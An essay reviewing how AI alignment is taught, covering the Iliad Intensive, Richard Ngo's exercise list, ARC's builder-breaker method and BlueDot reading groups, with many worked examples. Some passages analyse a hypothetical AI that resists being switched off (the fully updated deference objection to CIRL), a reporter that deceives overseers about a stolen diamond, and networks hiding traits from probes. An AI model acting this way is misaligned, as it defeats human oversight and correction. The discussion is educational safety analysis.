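For example, an agent might care about survival above all and use money only to break ties. Suppose we assign death a utility of 0, surviving with nothing 100, and surviving with a dollar 101. A gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving with the dollar and a 0.1 per cent chance of death then has an expected utility of about 100.9, so the agent should prefer it to surviving with nothing for certain. But the agent would refuse the gamble, because it won't accept any extra risk of death for money. Different utilities would only change how small the risk has to be, so expected utility can't represent this agent's preferences,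 which violate the axiom of continuity.

These exercises are good evidence that agent theory has something for newcomers to practise on. The definitions are exact, the theorems have known proofs, and the exercises build up to results that researchers cite.

### Agent foundations in a day

The agent foundations module covers coherence arguments, Löb's theorem, agents that reason about their successors, logical induction, decision theory, and the thermodynamics of optimisation. It has six and a half hours of learning, so students have only about an hour for each topic. This is enough time to follow a proof of Löb's theorem, which *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* also sets as an exercise, but not to become confident in using the theorem.

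Logical induction shows how a definition can give learners something to prove. By definition, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from a logical inductor at limited risk. This implies that the probability the inductor assigns to each sentence, which acts as its price, must converge. Suppose the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at 40 cents, sell it at 60, and repeat, making 20 cents each time and never having more than 40 cents at stake. The trader's profits would be unlimited, which contradicts the definition. The full proof must handle some restrictions on traders, but a student can find this part of the argument on their own.

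Decision theory offers fewer such conclusions. *Updateless decision theory* recommends the policy that would have looked best before you learned anything about your situation. Suppose a fair coin comes up tails, and someone who reliably predicts people's choices asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, they would have given you $10,000, but only if they had predicted that you would pay after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so updateless decision theory recommends paying.

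Students can check that calculation, but it doesn't settle whether people should pay once they have seen the coin land tails. Philosophers and alignment researchers still disagree about which decision theory is right, so an exercise can have a definite answer only if it specifies which theory to apply.

### When a theorem depends on how people behave

The module on reward learning theory includes a theorem that relies on assumptions about how people choose. Developers often train language models by asking people to compare two responses, fitting a reward function to their choices, and training the model to get a high reward. Iliad's materials show that this method finds the right objective if people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they usually choose the better response and make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger.

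More exactly, if R is how good a response really is, a Boltzmann-rational person prefers response A to response B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))), so R(A) − R(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)). If people choose A about 73 per cent of the time, A is better by 1 unit. With enough comparisons, we can work out every difference in reward, which is all we need to rank the responses.

The calculation depends on these mistakes. If people chose A every time, the formula would give an infinite difference, so we would know that A was better but not by how much. The students then consider how real people depart from the assumption, such as when they can't judge complicated behaviour. No formula can measure how serious these departures are, so a learner could prove the theorem and still not know whether the training method is safe.

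Debate has a similar structure. In this proposal, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge who couldn't solve the problem unaided. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps. One system states what the calculation looks like halfway through, and the other says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on that half. Because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, after 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check.

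Students study proofs about which problems a judge could decide in this way. They also study *obfuscated arguments*, which are wrong but contain a faulty step that neither debater can find. The proofs assume debaters with ideal abilities, so they don't show how well debate would work with real AI systems. In both modules the mathematics has an answer key, but deciding whether its assumptions hold requires experiment or judgement.

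### What did students think of it?

While the April course was still running, Iliad had the impression that students liked exercises, coding and a variety of activities. Afterwards, Iliad reported that participants generally liked the course, would recommend it, and thought it offered something hard to find elsewhere. It also reported two complaints: teaching quality was uneven and sometimes fell below the organisers' own standards, and some participants weren't convinced by the choice of topics.

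Iliad illustrated these points with selected testimonials, so we can't tell how common each view was. ARENA's self-ratings have serious weaknesses, but they allow comparisons between weeks and cohorts. Iliad also didn't report how many students chose the proofs over ARENA's code. Even a sample of 16 would have been interesting, because people rarely get to choose between theory and programming with good exercises for both, though a group selected for its mathematics might have been unusually keen on proofs.

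The uneven teaching is unsurprising, since the course was new and specialists in many different subjects wrote the modules. ARENA's experience suggests that exercises improve with repeated use. The complaint about topics may be harder to resolve because alignment researchers don't agree on what all of them need to learn, whereas a physics department can tell a student who dislikes thermodynamics that every physicist needs it.

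### Later courses and other users

Iliad is expanding the course quickly. Iliad's *Announcement* listed courses in April, June and August, and *Announcing* (2026) added one each in September, October and November. The August course, in Berkeley, lasted three weeks, and the autumn courses alternated between London and Berkeley. Iliad had said it might take up to 30 people at a time if enough promising people applied. Neither announcement reports results, so the April feedback is still the main evidence about the course's quality.

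Lang and colleagues plan to keep revising the modules and eventually move them to a regularly updated website. A commenter on Iliad's release post reported adding the April version to the recommended reading for the latest Dovetail fellowship, a programme in agent foundations, and said that people there "really liked it".

The Iliad Intensive curriculum also comes first on the list of suggested readings for *Mathematics for AI Safety* (Fields Institute, 2026), a graduate course taught by Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto. The course runs from September to December, with places for 60 students in Toronto and online. Students are graded on a final project that should aim to contribute something new to the field. The listing therefore shows that a mathematician considers the materials useful, but not that students do the exercises.

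Other mathematical courses draw on different material. Roth, in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, also covers debate but starts with voting theory. Suppose three people rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of the agent that lost money to the trader, even though each person's preferences are consistent. A student can verify this in a minute, and it is a problem for anyone training an AI system on many people's preferences.

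### What still has no answer key

The Iliad Intensive partly closes the gap in textbook exercises for alignment. Newcomers with enough mathematics can now practise on agent theory, learning theory and debate and compare their proofs with published solutions. The prerequisites are still demanding, and published solutions don't identify missing steps in a student's own proof, but the same is true of textbook exercises in university mathematics.

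The claim still holds for conceptual work. In the introductory module, students study approaches to breaking the alignment problem into parts, objections to these approaches, and different views of how hard the problem is. Iliad's summary of the module mentions no problems for them to solve. The passage on coherence that Thornley objected to shows that a course with good mathematical exercises can still present a disputed conceptual claim as settled.

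Formalisation falls between the two. In the module on abstractions, students learn a definition of *natural latents*, which are meant to capture concepts that different minds would share. They can study theorems about when two agents' concepts will match. But, as in Garrabrant's exercises, they start from a definition that somebody else invented.

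## Can exercises train conceptual skill without mathematics?

Four years before the Iliad Intensive, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, tried to write exercises for the kind of question that such courses usually leave to discussion. His *Alignment research exercises* (2022) contains a few dozen tasks on subjects from reward learning to evolutionary biology. They range from standard machine learning knowledge to open research questions. Ngo gave most of them one to three stars for difficulty, but he had not tried them all and warned that the ratings might be significantly off. He also asked learners to keep considering whether each exercise was useful, and why.

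The table sorts the list's 39 main tasks by how a learner could check an answer.

| Answer check | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation or proof | 5 | Divide the money from selling shoes |
| Known experimental outcome | 1 | Predict how insects evolved |
| Linked explanation or opinion | 14 | Explain why a proposed method doesn't solve alignment |
| None provided | 19 | Find the best counterargument to a claim about neural networks |

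These figures count a task with several parts as one task. They exclude the machine learning topics that Ngo meant mainly as pointers to open questions, and four entries in agent foundations that only name a topic or another problem set. Some tasks could fit in more than one row. For example, Ngo asks why a system that learns by playing against itself may fail to find an optimal strategy outside two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He links no answer, but a small example answers the question. A system that learns to drive with copies of itself may settle on the left side of the road, then crash into drivers who learned to use the right.

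The linked answers also vary in how settled they are. One task is to explain why most species produce roughly equal numbers of males and females. Suppose 60 males and 40 females have 120 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring and the females three. Parents who tend to have daughters will therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread until daughters are no longer scarce. A learner who missed this argument can probably see that it works as soon as they read it, but that isn't true of every answer on the list.

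### Dividing the money from the shoes

The shoe exercise comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people share what they earn together. The *core* of a game is the set of ways to divide the earnings that no group could improve on by breaking away and trading only among themselves. In Ngo's exercise, the learner has to find the core of a game in which 1,000 people each own a left shoe, 1,001 people each own a right shoe, and a pair sells for 10 dollars.

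An even split, with 5 dollars to each member of a pair, isn't in the core because it leaves out one right-shoe owner. That owner could offer a left-shoe owner 6 dollars and keep 4, and both would gain.

Everybody together can sell 1,000 pairs for 10,000 dollars. If we remove any one right-shoe owner, the others can still earn 10,000 dollars. In the core, the others must therefore get at least that much, which leaves nothing for the person we removed. We could have removed any right-shoe owner, so they all get nothing.

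Any left-shoe owner and any right-shoe owner could break away and earn 10 dollars together, so between them they must already get at least 10. Right-shoe owners get nothing, so each left-shoe owner gets at least 10. There are 1,000 left-shoe owners and only 10,000 dollars, so each gets exactly 10.

No group can improve on this division. A group with *a* left shoes can sell at most *a* pairs, so it can earn at most 10*a* dollars. Its left-shoe owners already get that much.

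The result depends on the one spare shoe out of 2,001. If there were 1,000 of each, any single price for left shoes between 0 and 10 dollars would give a division in the core. A companion exercise also has many solutions. Two men have three gloves each, and any two gloves sell for 5 dollars. Each man can earn 5 dollars alone, and together they can earn 15, so the core contains every division of the 15 dollars that gives each at least 5.

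This exercise has a clear answer because the definition of the core determines what counts as an answer, but that doesn't tell us whether real traders would reach that outcome. If the right-shoe owners agreed to sell only as a block, the left-shoe owners could earn nothing without them, and the argument would no longer force the right-shoe owners' share down to zero. The conceptual part of the problem is noticing that the core assumes people can break away freely, and Ngo doesn't ask about that assumption.

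### What happened to the insects?

Ngo's prediction task uses an old study that tested whether insects would evolve to restrain their own breeding. The scientists kept the insects in separate groups and bred from the smaller groups. Learners have to predict the outcome before they look it up.

Yudkowsky discusses the study in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. Some biologists once thought that predators voluntarily limited their breeding to avoid eating all their prey. But a fox that has fewer cubs leaves more rabbits for every fox nearby, including foxes that haven't limited their breeding. In a simulation that Yudkowsky cites, restraint reduced an animal's fitness by 3 per cent, and groups of only restrained animals did twice as well as groups with none. Both types survived in groups of 25, but the unrestrained animals took over in groups of 50.

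The biologist Michael Wade created more favourable conditions in a laboratory with flour beetles and published the results in 1976. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014), after nine rounds of selection the beetles bred for large groups averaged 178 to a group, and those bred for small groups averaged 20. In Yudkowsky's telling, the adults in the small groups had evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to restrain themselves.

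This is a good exercise because many people will get it wrong, and if they wrote their prediction down, they can't easily pretend afterwards that they got it right. Ngo then asks whether a particular bias influenced the prediction. Yudkowsky argues that biologists began with an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for reasons why nature would produce it.

But the popular version simplifies the answer. Wade's own summary attributes the differences in group size to changes in fertility, development time and body weight as well as cannibalism, so a learner who predicted slower breeding may not have been entirely wrong. The groups Wade left alone for comparison also shrank, from over 200 adults to about 50.

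People also draw different lessons from such experiments. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson argues that they show how effective selection between groups can be. His favourite example is William Muir's work with hens kept several to a cage. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because those hens had been bullying their cagemates. Production rose by 160 per cent in six generations when he instead bred from all the hens in the most productive cages.

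The hens would make a good second exercise. A learner who concluded from the beetles that selecting groups always has ugly results would predict the wrong outcome, but one who understood the mechanism would ask what makes a cage productive and might well think of peaceful hens. Yudkowsky and Wilson could both accept these results and still disagree about how often such conditions occur in nature, so even an exercise with a known outcome leaves some interpretation open.

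### An answer that didn't convince

Ngo asks learners to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) doesn't solve the alignment problem, and gives the question two stars. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described CIRL as a game in which a person and an AI system both do well when the person's goals are met, but only the person knows those goals at the start. The AI system learns them by working with the person.

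Supporters hope that an AI system that is uncertain about our goals will let us switch it off. Suppose the system assigns probability one half to each of two goals a person might have. Acting on the right goal is worth 10 to the person and acting on the wrong one is worth −10, so the expected score for acting now is 0. If the system lets the person switch it off, they will do the job themselves, which is worth 6 under either goal. The system therefore gets a higher expected score by letting the person switch it off.

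In the linked answer, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, the system has another option. It could avoid being switched off, watch the person until it was sure of their goal, and then act. If the delay lowers the payoff by 1, this option is worth 9, so the system will resist being switched off.

If one of the two goals is right, this may not be so bad, since the person gets 9 instead of 6. If neither is right, the system will still become confident in whichever goal fits its observations better and expect to score 9. The person might get −10, and can't switch it off. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a system that will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The system is unsure about the colour but not about the paperclips, so watching people more closely won't help.

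Supporters of CIRL can answer that the system should start with a wider range of possible goals. The dispute is then about whether anyone knows how to specify a range that includes the right goal, and how to give a correct account of how people's behaviour reveals their goals.

One reader who followed Ngo's link had great difficulty seeing how the answer was relevant, because they couldn't connect its several assumptions about agents and utility functions to the claim that a system trained with CIRL would be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's author also struggled with the argument for a long time. The reader proposed another answer, that people can teach a system only what they can demonstrate or explain. On this view, such teaching is unlikely to be enough for a system with superhuman abilities, so nobody would use CIRL to train one.

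A commenter under *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* was also unpersuaded by the problem of fully updated deference, but rejected the approach for other reasons. Ngo later suggested a different objection in *Some conceptual alignment research projects*. He proposes a post explaining that uncertainty helps only if the system has an accurate model of how people choose, which is about as hard to get as an accurate model of what they want. For example, without an accurate estimate of how often people blunder, a system can't determine whether somebody who leaves their queen undefended at chess wants to lose or is just bad at chess.

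These objections are compatible, and a strong answer might include several of them. But a learner who thought of the reader's objection would find nothing like it on the linked page, and might conclude that they had failed when they had found a different problem with CIRL.

### A question with no answer attached

Judea Pearl is a computer scientist known for work on the mathematics of cause and effect. In the list, Ngo describes Pearl as arguing that neural networks trained only to predict data can't learn to reason about interventions, and asks for the strongest counterargument.

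A barometer's needle usually falls before a storm. Someone who has only watched barometers and the weather can predict storms from the needle, but may not know whether pushing the needle down would cause one. Language models might not have this limitation, because they learn from text, which includes many descriptions of people intervening in things and what happened next. A critic could respond that repeating these descriptions isn't the same as reasoning about a new case.

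Somebody who tried the exercise couldn't think of a convincing counterargument and asked for help in the comments. Someone replied that Pearl had not claimed this was impossible for neural networks, only complained that AI researchers weren't interested in it. Someone also asked for a better source for Pearl's view, because the linked magazine article wasn't quite satisfactory. The learner was stuck on an argument that Pearl may not have made, and they couldn't have discovered this from the exercise.

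Other exercises have no lasting answer. One is to find the hardest task for which OpenAI's models can both write a plan and carry out every step. Learners get real feedback by testing the models, but the answer changes with every new one.

### Proposing solutions and breaking them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, works on open problems in a way that gives feedback sooner. A *builder* proposes a method for training an AI system. A *breaker*, who can be the same person, then describes a possible situation in which the method would fail, and the builder tries to fix the method.

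ARC's best-known use of this method is on eliciting latent knowledge, the open problem that both career guides suggest to newcomers. In ARC's example, a system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may be able to predict this, but the person watching the camera would see nothing wrong. ARC wants to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that truthfully answers "Is the diamond still there?"

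The builder might begin by training the reporter on cases in which people already know the answer. Suppose there are 1,000 of these cases and the camera is accurate in all of them. The breaker then imagines a reporter that answers with whatever a person watching the camera would believe. It gets all 1,000 cases right, as a truthful reporter would, so the training can't distinguish between the two. Their answers differ only after training, when the thief puts up the photograph.

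A learner can check this counterexample without an expert by confirming that the two reporters agree in every training case and disagree in a later one that matters. The builder has no equally good check, because a proposal that survives may have a flaw that a weak breaker missed.

ARC's report on the problem presents a series of proposals with counterexamples. A learner could stop after each proposal, write down a flaw, and then read on, which would turn part of an unsolved problem into an exercise. Ngo instead asks for a whole new proposal, suitable for a prize that ARC was offering, and gives the task three stars. One commenter on Ngo's list wrote that *Circuits*, a series of articles on interpretability, leads readers through a problem to help them understand the authors' thinking, while ARC's report is designed to get people to contribute.

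ARC received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded prizes to 32 of them. This is evidence that the problem was clear enough for outsiders to make progress that experts valued. But ARC judged the proposals, not how much entrants had learned, so the contest doesn't show whether they became better researchers.

Vivek Hebbar, who worked with Nate Soares of MIRI, wrote another list of open problems. Applicants who wanted the two as mentors had to answer them, and MIRI offered prizes for good responses. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* praises how well the problems encouraged people to develop their own ideas and put their confusions into words, while still giving them some structure. This is one person's impression, and the feedback still depended on experts reading the answers.

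A related application task asked people to summarise an alignment idea in at most 100 words, then describe in another 100 what would have to be true for it to work. The second part is a useful exercise for a breaker, who can look for a counterexample to each assumption.

### Recognising a familiar pattern

John Wentworth's *Framing Practicum* trains something closer to what Kuhn thought students learn from exemplars, which is seeing a new situation as like a familiar one. Each post in the series introduces an idea from mathematics without requiring calculations. Learners practise noticing where the idea applies, then asking the questions it suggests.

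The post on *stable equilibrium* begins with a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls back to the bottom if we push it, but settles somewhere else if we tip the bowl. Learners then must come up with three stable equilibria unlike any they have seen before, which should take 15 to 30 minutes. As a bonus exercise, they say what would change each equilibrium and what they could safely ignore.

One reader suggested the number of houses on fire in a city. It is usually close to zero, and when it rises, firefighters bring it back down. A single extra fire makes little difference in the long run, but closing half the fire stations might. The reader also suggested a very heavy rock, because heavy things tend not to change. A reply helped show why this example is weaker. If we cover the rock in mud, the mud will eventually come off and the rock will return to its old weight, but if we break a piece off,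 the rock will stay lighter.

Learners can therefore partly check their answers against the definition, by imagining the system disturbed in each direction and asking whether it recovers. But they can't look up whether an example is interesting, and Wentworth's rules limited how much other people could help. He asked commenters to build on unusual ideas instead of attacking weak ones, and said he would remove unkind comments even if they were valuable. These rules probably led more people to post answers, but someone with a bad example might not find out that it was bad.

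The post on stable equilibrium received 22 answers, and at least one person who answered went on to write an exercise. In that exercise, *Framing Practicum*, DirectedEvolution (2021) covered semistable equilibria, which recover from a disturbance in one direction but not the other. For example, a ball on a narrow ledge rolls back if we push it up the slope behind, but not if we push it over the edge. The answers and the new exercise are evidence that people enjoyed the format and could reuse it. Wentworth hopes the exercises will also help people with unfamiliar problems, but the answers don't test whether they do.

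### Practising on puzzles

Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, has tried to train general problem-solving with puzzles unrelated to alignment. One is the computer game *Baba Is You*, in which the player pushes around word blocks that form the rules of the level. For example, if the blocks spell "Wall is stop", nobody can walk through walls until the player pushes one of the words out of line.

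People usually solve such levels by trial and error. In Arnold's exercise, the learner first studies the level without moving, writes a complete plan, and tries to anticipate what might surprise them. Then they play, and they soon discover any mistake. If the plan fails because they misread a rule, they can ask what would have made them check the rule.

Arnold has used physics puzzles in a similar way. The learner thinks about a puzzle until they are confident of the answer, and only then looks it up. Over many puzzles, they can learn how far to trust their confidence. Somebody who is 95 per cent sure of each of 20 answers should get about one wrong. If they get six wrong, they probably stopped thinking too early.

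The game gives much better feedback than most conceptual exercises, but the skill it trains is further from alignment research. The designer gave every level a solution and rules that make it possible to find, but a research problem may have neither. Arnold's evidence that the habits carry over is largely his own experience of returning to his usual work after practising them. A better test would be to give the puzzles to half of a group of newcomers, then have researchers assess everyone's attempts at a new alignment problem without knowing who had practised.

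### Making a vague question checkable

Ngo had a similar concern about feedback when a reader suggested adding an exercise on interpretability. Learners would investigate some neurons in a kind of network that researchers hadn't yet studied this way. Ngo liked the direction but thought the task was too broad, because learners wouldn't know where to start or how much progress they were making.

Narrower questions help with this. One of Ngo's tasks is to estimate how much information different kinds of human feedback give an AI system. The task has no single answer as stated, but a choice between two responses can provide at most one bit of information, and a choice of the best of eight at most three, because 2³ = 8. A learner can check these limits before attempting the harder question of how much information people's choices provide in practice.

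The question about CIRL could also become several smaller ones. An author could give learners the example with two possible goals and ask how much value the system can lose by waiting and still resist being switched off. It resists if 10 minus the loss is more than 6, so the loss must be below 4. The author could then add that neither goal is right, and ask learners to find the flaw in the claim that the system will correct itself by watching people. Finally, learners could write down what they expect a simple program to do in this situation, then run the program. A commenter under Ngo's list recommended small simulated worlds to show that two descriptions of an agent's goals can fit almost everything it has done so far but imply different behaviour elsewhere.

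Writing a prediction down matters because the right answer often seems obvious in hindsight. Ngo originally linked to a solution before telling readers to try the problem. Another commenter suggested reversing the order, in case people clicked too soon, and Ngo did.

That instruction came from an exercise in rederiving a known result about HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano's first version could solve only problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. He later defined a stronger version that could answer any yes-or-no question that a computer program can settle, however long it takes. Learners have to invent a definition with this power before reading Christiano's.

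The exercise has three stars and requires some knowledge of computability, but it trains formalisation, which the mathematical problem sets mostly leave out. Learners know what the definition has to achieve and must write one that does. Their answer may differ from Christiano's and still be right, as long as they can prove it has the required power.

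## What do reading groups teach in place of problem sets?

Two years before Ngo published his list of exercises, he was writing a course for people who found a Cambridge reading group too hard. The group discussed technical AI safety papers, and newcomers kept dropping out because they couldn't follow the conversation. At the time, the usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to researchers. When the organisers opened the second run of the new course to online applicants, 230 people applied. The course became AGI Safety Fundamentals, which the nonprofit BlueDot Impact later took over.

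In Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, participants meet in groups of four to six for an hour and a half each week. They spend about two hours beforehand on the readings and one exercise of their choice. A facilitator leads the discussion, using written prompts that participants needn't have thought about in advance. Ngo expects most people to find some of the readings confusing and hopes the discussion will help. He refers people who want to learn programming or machine learning to other courses.

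Some groups require less preparation. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a summer reading group at MIT, assigns no work outside its weekly meetings.

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) divides a 110-minute session into short activities. In the interpretability session, participants spend five minutes writing down what they remember about circuits, without looking at the readings. They then answer questions in pairs for nine minutes and go through the answers with the whole group for twelve. Later they spend seven minutes browsing features that Anthropic researchers found inside a language model, looking for one that is interesting or that the researchers seem to have misinterpreted.

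In another session, each participant teaches a partner about a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Some of the partners then explain the method to the whole group from memory, and the person who taught them says whether the summary is accurate. This checks the learner's answer, but only against the teacher's understanding, so if the teacher misread the paper, an accurate summary will repeat the mistake.

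### Interpretability and agent foundations in the 2023 syllabus

BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* includes units on interpretability and agent foundations. For interpretability, the *Resources* page lists two hours of reading and nine learning outcomes, such as explaining how circuits are found. For agent foundations, BlueDot Impact lists an hour and 40 minutes of reading and four outcomes. Learners should be able to explain embedded agency and logical decision theory, define AIXI and explain why no computer can run it, and use a *causal influence diagram* to show that an agent has an incentive to influence its environment.

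These outcomes are similar in that learners don't have to analyse a model in one unit or prove a theorem in the other. BlueDot also tells them they needn't remember AIXI's exact formula. The outcome closest to a textbook exercise is in agent foundations and involves causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what and mark the agent's decisions and rewards.

Suppose a recommender system chooses which posts to show people and gets a reward for each click. The posts affect readers' opinions, which affect what they click on. In a causal diagram, a path therefore runs from the system's decision through readers' opinions to its reward, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. Now suppose the designers instead reward it for the clicks they would expect from readers' original opinions. The system can't affect those, so the path through current opinions disappears,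 along with the incentive to change them.

A learner can check this answer by tracing the arrows, but the diagram doesn't show whether those arrows are right for a real recommender system.

### Do the prompts work as exercises?

Ngo's earlier version covers agent foundations in the same week as governance and careers. Only one of that week's three exercises is clearly about agent foundations: "What are the most important disanalogies between POMDPs and the real world?" A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to earn rewards but has incomplete information about the state of its environment.

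The prompt is incomplete because a difference could be important for one purpose and not for another. The readings on embedded agency suggest some answers, for example that a real agent is part of its environment, but Ngo gives no model answer. Learners can check whether a difference exists but not whether it is among the most important. The prompt does meet the fourth condition, since researchers often improve a model by noticing what it leaves out.

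A narrower question could meet all four. Suppose a robot sees a light that is equally likely to be red or green, and a minute later has to press the button of the same colour. In between, there is a 50 per cent chance that a magnet wipes its memory. In a standard POMDP, the agent can base its choice on everything it has observed, so the best agent always presses the correct button. If the magnet wipes the real robot's memory, it has to guess, so it is right only ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75 per cent of the time. The POMDP leaves out the possibility of the environment damaging the agent's memory.

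One of Ngo's interpretability exercises is about training a network not to have a cognitive trait, such as a tendency to plan. The network might instead keep the trait in a form that is harder to detect. Learners have to choose a trait that researchers can already detect, then design an experiment to test whether this happens.

A simple version could use a *probe*, a small program trained to read information from a network's internal state. Suppose a probe can tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the network is processing French. We train the network until the probe does no better than chance, then train a new probe on the altered network. If the new probe is also 95 per cent accurate, the network still has the information in another form. If the new probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that probes of this kind can't read.

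This exercise has no model answer either, and a beginner may not notice a flaw in their experiment. But they could run it and learn from the result, which nobody can do with the question about POMDPs. They would also practise choosing an experiment, whereas ARENA's notebooks mostly provide one.

Ngo did provide answers for an optional introductory week on machine learning. In one exercise, learners work out what happens to a neural network without its *nonlinearities*, the steps that stop its output from being a simple weighted sum of its inputs. If one layer turns x into 3x + 2 and the next turns y into 4y − 5, together they turn x into 4(3x + 2) − 5 = 12x + 3. This is another straight line, which a single layer could have produced. A common nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero. If we apply it to x and to −x and add the results, we get the absolute value of x, whose graph is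 a V. No stack of linear layers can produce that graph. The exercise meets all four conditions, so a reading group can include textbook exercises.

### What happened to agent foundations at BlueDot?

In early 2023, groups could study agent foundations instead of the default, governance. Reynolds (2023) reports in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* that the group he facilitated chose agent foundations, although he would have preferred governance. This is only one group, but the lack of exercises evidently didn't deter its members.

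By March 2024, BlueDot Impact's course had a session on interpretability but none on agent foundations. That October, BlueDot listed agent foundations among the areas the course had left out, while calling it "in some ways" the basic science of alignment. It also acknowledged that most of the course covered fairly empirical research on today's kinds of AI systems, and that future systems might be different.

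Agent foundations doesn't seem to have returned. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a participant's account of the current course, mentions material on the technical challenge, training safer models, interpretability and detection, minimising harm, and how to start contributing. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, on interpretability, covers probes and how to audit a model for hidden objectives. It offers ARENA's exercises as optional material, so people who enjoy the readings can go straight on to practice. The older agent foundations pages are still online, but BlueDot recommends its newer courses.

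The participant, a software engineer, writes that the unit on mechanistic interpretability changed what they were working on. The thesis about exercises would predict this, but a simpler explanation is that people are unlikely to take up a subject their introductory course doesn't cover, whether or not it has good exercises.

### Courses and reading lists for theory

BlueDot Impact's *Alignment 201*, a more advanced course, offers agent foundations as one of three tracks, alongside eliciting latent knowledge and the science of deep learning. *Unit 7* has four readings for this track: *Embedded Agency*, a blog post on logical induction, an overview of infra-Bayesianism, and a talk on finite factored sets, which are Garrabrant's alternative to the standard mathematics of cause and effect. Together they should take 2 hours and 50 minutes, about 43 minutes each. That is enough time to learn what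 each theory is for, but much less than most people would need to learn to use one. In Diffractor's exercise sheet, for example, learners work through many proofs to reach a single main theorem of infra-Bayesianism.

People can also study theory alone. *Self-study*, a directory of courses and reading lists, includes Alignment Ecosystem Development's "Agent Foundations for Superintelligence-Robust Alignment". This guide covers the ideas of people who expect that aligning a superintelligence will require well-specified proposals based on a strong theoretical understanding. The directory also includes Kosoy's math-heavy reading list for learning theory. A reading list can help people find the right papers in the right order, but someone working through it alone has no partner to notice when they misunderstand one.

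In the 2010s, MIRI's research guide recommended textbooks on subjects such as logic, computability and probability, as well as MIRI's own papers. Readers could test themselves on the prerequisites with the textbooks' exercises, but had little to practise on when they reached the papers. From 2014, MIRI also supported MIRIx workshops, in which local groups met to study its research or work on open problems. Garrabrant wrote *Fixed Point Exercises* partly for these groups, and Ngo later suggested the exercises as a final project for participants interested in agent foundations.

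Not every group sets problems. According to its notes on agent foundations, one local group spent about half an hour reading a textbook chapter and discussing definitions, then listened to a talk by Yudkowsky.

### Evidence from science courses

Education researchers have compared ways of teaching much more carefully than alignment organisations have. The best-known evidence for learning by doing is *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Freeman, Eddy and colleagues. It combined 225 studies that compared traditional lectures with *active learning* in undergraduate courses. In active learning, students do something in class besides listen, such as solving problems in groups.

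The team began with more than 640 studies. According to the University of Maine's *Student Grades Improve, Failure Rate Drops in Active-Learning STEM Classes*, they kept only those in which the two groups of students were equally able, had the same instructors, and took the same exam or answered questions from the same pool.

Freeman and colleagues found that active learning raised scores by an average of 0.47 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Around 34 per cent of students failed under lecturing, compared with 22 per cent under active learning. The size of the benefit did not differ statistically significantly between disciplines.

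In 2023, Amedee Martella and colleagues checked the studies in the meta-analysis against 12 controls that help rule out other explanations for a result, and found that no study met all 12. This makes the exact size of active learning's benefit less certain, but it doesn't show that active learning fails.

The meta-analysis doesn't support replacing discussions with problem sets in alignment courses. Freeman's team counted discussion in class as active learning, so a BlueDot session would qualify. The evidence suggests that such a session is probably better than a lecture on the same readings, but it doesn't establish whether problem sets are better than discussion.

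The studies also measured learning with exams that had agreed answers. Active learning would probably help students with the parts of the coherence argument that have such answers. But no exam could show which group had become better at judging whether advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

An alignment course could run a more relevant comparison. It could give everyone the same readings, randomly assign half of the participants to an hour of discussion and the other half to an hour of narrow problems, and then ask everyone to find the flaw in an argument they hadn't seen. Markers could grade the answers without knowing who had been in which group.

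BlueDot's sessions end with participants writing down what they learned and how the session went. Their answers help improve the course, but people can misjudge how much they have learned. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard reported that physics students learned more in active classes than in lectures but felt they had learned less.

### Can participants produce new work?

Reading groups teach a shared vocabulary well. Someone who has explained superposition or embedded agency to a partner from memory can follow a conversation that uses the term. The original problem in Cambridge was that people couldn't follow such conversations.

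Reading groups also expose people to disagreement. In one of BlueDot Impact's activities, participants vote on statements such as "We must 'solve' moral philosophy to align AI with human values", then spend ten minutes in pairs finding the beliefs behind their different votes. One person might think an aligned AI system follows its user's instructions, while the other imagines a system that will run much of the world without instructions. They may discover that they disagree more about what "align" means than about moral philosophy. Separating these questions is a large part of conceptual research and would be hard to practise alone.

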